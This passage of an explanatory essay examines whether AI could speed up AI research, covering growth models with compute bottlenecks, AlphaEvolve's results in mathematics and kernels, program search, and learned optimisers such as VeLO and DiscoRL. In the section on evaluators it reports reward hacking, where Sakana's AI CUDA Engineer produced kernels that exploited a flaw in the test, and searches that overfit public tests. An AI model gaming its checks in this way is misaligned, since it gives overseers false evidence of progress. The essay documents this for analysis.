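So far R has stood for research as a whole, but AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Automation multiplies only the labour. Careful thought can make some experiments unnecessary, but at some point researchers have to test their ideas. Economists describe this imperfect substitution with a production function:

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

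Here K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If K stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and labour rises from 1 to 100, the effect on R depends on σ. If σ is 2, R rises about thirtyfold and has no ceiling. If σ is ½, R does not quite double, and even unlimited labour could only double it. Amdahl's law is a similar result in computing, where the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the overall gain.

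The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. Unlimited labour would then make software progress about thirty times as fast. The acceleration would eventually stop, but at that speed a decade of progress would take about four months.

Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, the earlier condition that λ exceeds β is enough for explosive growth. If σ is below 1, R cannot pass its ceiling however much labour there is, so software progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this fairly implausible.

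Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that period, so if computing and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted heavily towards computing. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the companies were also training larger models, so testing an idea at full scale took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

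The data, 27 yearly observations, are too poor to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu used.

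Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need. Whitfill and Wu observe that those algorithms make the largest training runs more efficient too. If companies respond by training more capable models, they can still run only the same number of full-scale experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. If they kept getting better at this, the bottleneck would ease. Chan and colleagues think such improvement is plausible but that more data is needed to settle the question.

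### More researchers or better ones

In the growth equation, a more capable AI counts the same as a larger number of weaker ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

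Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing over more tasks. A lasting acceleration needs a return above 1 on both.

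The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for each input, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. By design, the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so the 49% is not a complete forecast.

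### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that improvements get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. As evidence of diminishing returns, he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

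The chip example gives his argument little support. An 18-fold increase in research input is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period. That puts r near 5, though this estimate attributes to researchers some gains that came from better equipment. Better chips added few researchers, so progress in chips did not explode. Diminishing returns, which β measures, prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the feedback.

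Linear gains in performance don't settle the question either. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also rise by a roughly constant number of points each time training computation doubles. If each point makes research a fixed percentage more productive, research productivity grows exponentially as the index rises linearly. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, and estimates of σ, which range from zero to 2.58, vary too widely to rule it out.

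In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings, so a brilliant mind achieves little without tools, data and a civilisation to build on. He also observes that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he thinks science advances at a roughly steady pace even though its resources grow exponentially.

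Science is a limited precedent for AI that speeds up AI research. A discovery in physics does not create more physicists, but if AI did the research, a more efficient program could immediately run more researchers on the same computers. Chollet's evidence shows that ideas get harder to find, but it therefore reveals little about what happens when research input grows along with the technology. His point about surroundings still applies to AI research. Much of this research takes place on computers, where some tests are quick, but the largest training runs can take three months or more, and intelligence alone may not shorten them much.

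### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Most of these models start from AI that already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, with people still doing much of the work. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue even if staff and computing power stopped growing. For this, the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

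1. the returns to research effort, r;
2. the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point;
3. the number of ECI points gained per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured in natural logarithms.

The model uses an r of 1, on the basis that efficiency and research input both triple each year. The third number is 6.5, which means that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven ECI points. This figure comes from the effect of extra training computation, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect. The product then exceeds 1 only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

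Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point raises productivity by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clearly established benefit for engineers. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, but even 9% is below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough.

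By their formula, this conclusion would reverse if staff were about twelve times as productive and the other numbers stayed the same. It would also reverse if productivity rose fourfold and algorithmic efficiency grew about sevenfold a year. The sixfold estimate of that growth is just below this threshold, and the tenfold estimate is above it.

The second calculation depends heavily on the fourfold gain, which describes staff productivity, but research also needs computing power. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic estimates a fourfold gain for its researchers would less than double the overall pace of progress. If research effort had only doubled over those 16 points, the product would be about 0.6 even with the tenfold estimate.

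Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If most of the benefit came from the newest models, each recent point is worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising. Research input may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that means total research input is more than tripling each year, r is lower than they assumed, unless efficiency is also growing faster.

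Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. If training had two equally expensive parts and AI could improve only one of them, the gains would stop once that part was free and the total cost had halved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, starting with the low-hanging fruit. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

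Growing revenue could strengthen the feedback, because companies can spend it on more computers. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this for the whole economy and calculate that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector could be enough for explosive growth. But they assume that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck, which is the point in dispute. They also warn that an economy close to the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

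Two of the researchers behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better figures would have to come from the AI companies. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic reporting on how much of their research the companies have automated, or how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on what share of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI researchers.

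## Experiments in which programs search for better algorithms

The growth models represent AI research as a single quantity. In one part of that research, the search for better algorithms, a machine can already run the whole cycle of proposing a change, testing it and building on the result. Experiments with these searches give some idea of how large the gains are and how much people still have to contribute.

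### From random edits to language models

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, begins with a population of random programs. The computer runs each program and scores it on a measure such as how closely its outputs match a set of examples. It then makes a new generation from the high scorers by changing part of one program at random or swapping pieces between two. People write the rules for these changes by hand, and the rules don't depend on what the code does, so most of the new programs are useless.

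DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used a neural network to choose the steps in a search for ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks use in most of their calculations. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor scored its candidates by the number of multiplications, and they were confirmed by algebra to be exact. It found a method for 4×4 matrices that takes 47, but this works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

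AlphaDev (2023) searched for sequences of processor instructions that sort a few numbers, and scored them on correctness and speed. Like AlphaTensor, it needed a network trained for its kind of problem. FunSearch, from the same year, used a language model already trained on existing code. It searched for a single Python function and scored each candidate by its result, such as the size of a mathematical object it built. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch handled functions of up to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, and did not benefit from larger models.

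### How AlphaEvolve works

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores for any version of it. Comments in the code mark the parts that the system may change, which can run to hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws a program to improve from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
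2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations or research papers. A language model also suggests instructions, which the system evolves in a separate database.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
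4. The evaluator tests the edited program. It can do this as a cascade, in which small, easy tests remove the failures and only promising candidates go on to the expensive tests.
5. The program and its scores go into the database.

If AlphaEvolve always chose the top scorer, its database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. It therefore combines two older techniques, one that keeps the best program of each of several types and one that evolves separate populations, called islands. It needs thousands of suggestions rather than millions, so it is practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate.

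The evolved program can be one that searches for the answer. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimisation program that adjusts numbers until they describe a valid method. The evaluator ran each edited version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it did so. In 15 edits, the language models changed the rule for adjusting the numbers, added random noise, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator rounded the final numbers to such values to ensure the method was exact.

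Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In the matrix experiments, they removed five things one at a time: the evolution (so that every prompt began from the initial program), the added context, the evolved instructions, the stronger language model, and the ability to edit more than one component of the code. For a geometry problem, they removed only evolution and context. Every reduced version did worse than the full system. They averaged only three runs of each and published curves without a table of numbers, so the size of each contribution is uncertain. The result for the language model matters most for AI progress because it means that using a better model improves the search.

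### Results in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in which the goal is to find a mathematical object with the best possible value of some property. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

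AlphaEvolve later improved five lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network can grow before it must contain certain patterns. Each bound rose by one, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, and the old records had stood for 6 to 20 years. An improvement of one can be very hard to find when specialists have spent years looking. The 20% success rate is weak evidence about mathematics in general, because the method suits only some problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them.

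The most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind's public announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presented this as the first advance in this setting on Strassen's 1969 method, which uses 49. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those do not work on matrices made of blocks, so they cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

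*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) transforms AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only ordinary fractions. It cites an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first. A follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), presents a numerically more accurate version.

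The record has no practical effect on the cost of training AI. When additions are counted as well as multiplications, the most efficient version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 7n^2.7925 operations for large n×n matrices. The same technique reduces Strassen's method to about 5n^2.8074 operations, so the new method takes fewer only for matrices with billions of rows.

### Results on AI's own software

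AlphaEvolve sped up AI training by improving a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices, which it has to cut into tiles that suit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tiles, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and held out the other half for testing. The new rule, which took days instead of months to develop, made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

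These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time would save about 5%. Further searches on the same kernel would soon reach that limit.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a transformer relates different parts of a text to each other, by up to 32.5%, according to Google DeepMind. The gain was for one configuration of a model already in use, so it lowered the cost of running that model, not of training it. In Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle because a machine had run out of either memory or processing power. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though Google's other design tools found them independently.

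All these figures come from Google. The scheduling result is the most convincing because the company tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured the gain across its data centres.

A 1% gain is tiny compared with the usual pace of algorithmic progress. Doubling efficiency takes about 70 such gains (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2), each of which must still save 1% after the others are in place. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as one of the growth models assumes, matching that pace would take a 1% gain every two days. By the conversion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, making training 1% more efficient adds less than a tenth of a point to a model's ECI score.

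Gemini models found a faster kernel that helps to train later Gemini models, which creates a feedback loop. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle takes months. They don't show that the faster kernel made it easier for later models to find their next improvement, which recursive self-improvement would require.

### Whether the gains keep coming

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. The system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writing to storage in one of Google's databases by 20%. But the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so readers can't tell how much further, if at all, the system has reduced it since the first 1%.

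Some outside companies report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times faster to train and use. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search covered nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Google's gains were probably smaller in part because its engineers had already tuned Gemini's kernels heavily. The larger figures are also customers' own claims in an advertisement, which is unlikely to include searches that found nothing.

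In November 2026 Google also reported large gains in algorithms for quantum computers. Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 looked for ways to run known quantum algorithms with fewer resources, and compared ideas in a virtual conference every four hours. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that they cut the resources needed for a fusion research simulation by a factor of 11.8 and for an enzyme simulation by a factor of 2.5. The largest reduction, 290-fold, was for a routine that calculates the arcsine. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) explains that these figures measure the number of error-corrected quantum bits multiplied by the number of operations of one particularly resource-intensive type. No existing quantum computer can run these circuits, so the gains are still theoretical.

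Within a single search, most of the gain can come early. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), OpenEvolve, an open-source program built on AlphaEvolve's design, scored 0.850 on a held-out genomics test after ten evaluations. Its best score, after about a thousand evaluations, was 0.862. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and a perfect answer scores 1.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 searches by four open-source systems, each lasting 100 rounds. In the typical search, only four to six edits separated the starting program from the winner, and most of the other rounds produced programs that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit was adjusting a number. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely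 to raise its score. The language models in these searches were mostly small or mid-range, and stronger ones may waste fewer rounds.

One proposed remedy is to give a coding agent control over the search. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) found that coding agents left to themselves often stop once easy improvements run out, even with plenty of budget left. Its system, AEvo, keeps the agent going by managing the rounds, records and test results from outside. AEvo's best kernel took 1,138 processor cycles, the best published result its developers know of for 100 rounds of search.

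### Comparisons with repeated sampling

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, with two simple methods. Repeated sampling generates many independent programs with a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

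With a budget of $20 per method and problem, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine. Both of these simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Sequential sampling beat a specialised system in six of ten machine learning competitions, but repeated sampling did so in only two.

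This seems to conflict with the finding that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution. But Novikov and colleagues tested only two problems, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. It also led by a wide margin on some problems. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, it reached 593 spheres, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so a few of its losses may be due to chance. The comparison shows that simple methods are hard to beat on a small budget, but it doesn't settle whether evolution helps in a long search.

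In one of these cases, the formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved a bound in an uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of the cheaper methods also found 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in three out of three runs with the advice and only one out of three without it.

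Other work also shows that the setup is important. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, found, according to Gideoni and colleagues, that giving the system a relevant theorem could make the difference between a new result and none. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search may take days, but the project also includes those months of preparation, which AlphaEvolve doesn't automate.

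Independent versions of AlphaEvolve show that the general approach works, but researchers can't use them to check AlphaEvolve's exact performance because its code is private. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, had to compare its system with Google's published scores instead of running both under the same conditions.

### Why the evaluator matters so much

A language model can be useful in these searches even if most of its suggestions are wrong. If one suggestion in a thousand is an improvement, finding one takes about a thousand tests. Run one after another, these take 17 minutes at one second each, or almost three years at a day each. The test also has to show which suggestions are improvements. Timing a kernel is quick, and because the goal is speed, a new version that gives the same output in less time is an improvement.

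The quantum work shows that a program can be tested without running it. The agents had to write a proof that each circuit worked correctly within a stated resource limit, and a proof-checking program called Lean verified the proof. This works only for tasks that have an exact mathematical specification.

When a test has a loophole, a search is likely to find it. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made kernels much faster, then had to revise its claims after outsiders noticed that some of the kernels exploited a flaw in the test. This problem, called reward hacking, is more likely in a longer search because more programs are tried.

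Random error can lead a search to select a useless change even when there is no loophole to exploit. Suppose a search tests a thousand changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a typical random error of 0.5%. The change with the best score will appear to be about 1.6% better, which is more than AlphaEvolve's real gain in Gemini's training time. Testing that change again would expose the mistake.

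Gideoni and colleagues saw this effect when they searched for better scaffolds for answering competition maths questions. The winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions and did worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common of several answers from the model. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly during the search, repeated sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) likewise found that skipping the final retest lowered held-out scores on all four of its benchmarks.

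Overfitting to the test can also make a program appear to improve when it has become worse. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on the private tests of a programming contest and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private test.

Program search can already improve kernels, job scheduling and chip circuits with little supervision, because they have quick, reliable tests. New network designs and training methods are harder, because what matters is how they perform in a large model, and no company can put thousands of candidates through a full-size training run. Training on 10,000 chips for three months takes about 22 million chip-hours, enough for 220,000 of the largest evaluations AlphaEvolve can run, at 100 chip-hours each.

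A search can test candidates on small models first and promote only the best to larger ones. This works well if the ranking stays the same as models grow, but the ranking may change. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a search that tested only small models might have discarded the transformer for a design that was slightly better at that size. Better ways of predicting the results of large runs from small ones would therefore make program search useful for much more of AI research, even if the language models that propose the changes stayed the same.

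## Experiments in learning to learn

AlphaEvolve sped up software used to train AI models but left the learning procedure unchanged. A better learning procedure could help every model that developers train with it, and its benefit isn't limited by one kernel's share of the training time.

### The two-level problem

Let λ stand for whatever the outer loop can change, such as a learning rate or the weights of a network that computes updates, and let θ stand for what the inner loop learns. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, write learning to learn as one minimisation inside another. In slightly simplified form:

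λ* = argmin_λ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ(λ))

Here θᵢ(λ) is the result of learning task i with the settings λ, and Lᵢ is the error that remains on that task. The outer loop searches for the λ that minimizes the total error. In the earlier example, λ was the learning rate, θ was the guess at a hidden number, and the inner loop was ten steps long. The ten-step limit matters because many learning rates would have reached the same answer with unlimited time.

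Testing one value of λ takes a full set of inner training runs. If λ is one number, the outer loop can try several values. But ten values for each of six settings make a million combinations, and a learned update rule can have thousands of weights. There are three main ways to avoid trying every combination.

The first is to calculate a gradient through the inner loop. The computer works out how a small change in λ would alter the first update, how that would alter the second, and so on to the end, then multiplies these effects together. In the earlier example with a = 1, the error after ten steps is ½(1 − η)²⁰ times the square of the starting gap. If the gap is 1, the slope of this error with respect to η is −10(1 − η)¹⁹. At η = 0.1 the slope is about −1.4, so the outer loop correctly raises the learning rate. At η = 2.5 it is about 22,000, and with a hundred steps instead of ten it would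 be about 10³⁷, which is useless as a guide to how far to move.

Researchers usually deal with this by calculating the gradient over only a short stretch of training. But Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that this biases the result. An outer loop that covers only twenty steps at a time may favour a rule that makes quick early progress and then stalls.

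Evolution strategies avoid the gradient calculation. The computer makes many copies of λ with random noise added, runs the inner loop with each copy, and moves λ towards the copies that did well. This works for long inner loops, but it takes many runs to estimate even roughly which way to move λ.

The third way puts the inner loop inside a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations (the temporary values it computes) from one step to the next. The outer loop trains the network's weights on many tasks. On a new task the weights can stay fixed, because the activations hold information from earlier steps. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, for example, a network uncovered tiles on a 7×7 board, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each blue. At every step it received the board, its previous action and the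 reward for that action, so it could use the tiles it had already uncovered to choose the next one.

### Three early systems

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the usual update rule with a small recurrent network, which they applied separately to each weight of the model being trained. They trained this optimiser by passing gradients back through the model's training steps. It beat standard optimisers on tasks like those it was trained on, but failed when they changed the function that each artificial neuron in the model applies to its input.

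MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses ordinary gradient descent but learns the starting weights. Suppose each task is to find a hidden number, which is 4 in half the tasks and 10 in the other half, and each step halves the distance to it. One step from 0 leaves a gap of 2 or 5, while one step from 7 leaves a gap of 1.5 in both cases. The best start here is the average of the answers, but in a neural network it may be a set of weights that does badly on every task until a few steps of training adapt it. Finn and colleagues used MAML to train image classifiers that could learn new categories from as little as one picture of each.

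RL² (2016), by Yan Duan and colleagues, used the recurrent approach for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours* describes the same general setting, where the agent faces a newly drawn task and knows only its past states, actions and rewards. RL² kept the network's memory from one attempt at a task to the next, so an agent could explore a maze on its first attempt and head for the goal on its second.

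### Searching for network designs and whole algorithms

Other researchers automated the design of the learner. In neural architecture search, the outer loop chooses a network's layers and the connections between them, and the inner loop trains that network. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search that trained 12,800 image classifiers, using up to 800 graphics processors at once, and found a design about as good as the best ones designed by people. By 2018, a method that shared weights among the candidate networks had cut the search time to less than a day on one graphics processor.

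Much of the success came from the choice of search space. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search in the same spaces was competitive with leading methods. People had defined those spaces so well that even a random design was often good. Gideoni and colleagues later found similar evidence when they compared program search with repeated sampling.

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system from Google, left much more to the search by using program synthesis to produce the whole learning algorithm. It started with empty programs and, using only basic mathematical operations, evolved the code for setting up a learner, making predictions and learning from examples. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with refinements such as averaging the weights over time. This is impressive given the empty starting point, but the tasks were tiny, and most of what it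 found was already known.

Google's next search of this kind produced an optimiser called Lion in 2023, with a good deal of human help. The search started from optimisers designed by people, yet according to Goldie and colleagues it still had to evaluate 30,000 candidates in a single run. Lion keeps a running average of recent gradients and changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of a mixture of that average and the latest gradient. The company MosaicML used Lion that year to train MPT-7B, a useful open language model with about 7 billion weights.

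### VeLO and the cost of learned optimisers

VeLO, a learned optimiser that Google researchers released in 2022, is made of neural networks, whereas Lion is a short formula. For each layer of the model being trained, one network takes summaries of the recent gradients and errors as input and produces the weights of a second, smaller network, which computes the change to each number in the layer. Training VeLO with evolution strategies on thousands of tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to a thousand of Google's AI chips running for four months.

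"VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up" reported that VeLO, a learned optimiser, was at least four times as fast as Adam, a standard optimiser, on half of the benchmark tasks, and 16 times as fast on 14% of them, even after Adam's learning rate was tuned. Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months. If it made other training four times as fast, it would save that much computing once it had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of ordinary training. If it saved only 5%, it would have to replace 80,000.

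Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks: classifying images, predicting the properties of molecules, predicting clicks on advertisements and reconstructing medical scans. They compared it with five ordinary optimisers at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training error only on the molecules. On image classification, its training error was more than twice Adam's, but its error on held-out images was the lowest. VeLO was no faster than the ordinary optimisers at reducing training error.

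VeLO also needed tuning, because the user has to tell it how many steps the training will last. Given the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules in time but missed the one for advertisements. Given 75% of that number, the reverse happened. Four jobs are too few to show how VeLO performs in general, and it may still be fast on tasks that resemble its own training. But Rezk and colleagues didn't tune the ordinary optimisers, which should have helped VeLO.

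Learned optimisers now take much less compute to train. *Celo2* (2026) reports that its optimiser beat VeLO on large tasks after orders of magnitude less training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trained an optimiser called ELO-Celo2 on four simple image tasks, using networks with a single layer of 32 units. The optimiser transferred strikingly well from these small tasks, beating well-tuned AdamW, a common version of Adam, on every test, including tests on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

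But on language models, ELO-Celo2 was only competitive with Muon, an optimiser designed by people. Muon uses the matrix structure of a layer's weights, whereas AdamW treats them as separate numbers. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon trains models with billions of weights about twice as efficiently as AdamW. That is one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 months of progress at the pace that Chan and colleagues assume. A developer who already uses Muon would gain no further efficiency from a learned optimiser that only matches it.

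Learned optimisers can also take part in a feedback loop. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues started with a population of random learned optimisers and had them train one another, without a human-designed optimiser. Progress was slow at first and sped up as the optimisers improved. This comes close to recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense, since a better optimiser helped to produce the next one. The process may not be able to continue for long, because there is a limit to how much faster a better update rule can make training on a given set of tasks.

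### DiscoRL

Learned rules have had their clearest success in reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions, which estimate future reward. The rule they trained in simple settings such as grid worlds also worked on Atari video games. In 2025, several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind published a much larger effort, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

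In an ordinary algorithm, people decide what the agent predicts and how it corrects its predictions. DeepMind's DQN, for example, predicts the future reward from each action and moves that prediction towards the reward received plus the predicted value of the next state. A DiscoRL agent outputs probabilities for its actions and some extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate meta-network takes in these outputs, along with the agent's actions and rewards, and produces a target for each output. The inner loop changes the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

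The outer loop trains the meta-network, as Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule.
2. A large population of agents learns with this shared rule, each in its own environment.
3. The system measures how well the agents do and calculates, with gradients through their updates, how to change the meta-network so that they would do better.
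4. The process repeats, with fresh agents replacing old ones. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, gives the lifetime of an agent as 20 million to 200 million steps.

After the search, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and anyone can use the rule to train new agents. Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions had acquired their own meanings. Some forecast large rewards, and others forecast how uncertain the agent's later choices would be.

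The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The researchers then tested it unchanged on two collections outside its training set: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Adding these two collections to the training set produced Disco103. They tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and that it improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

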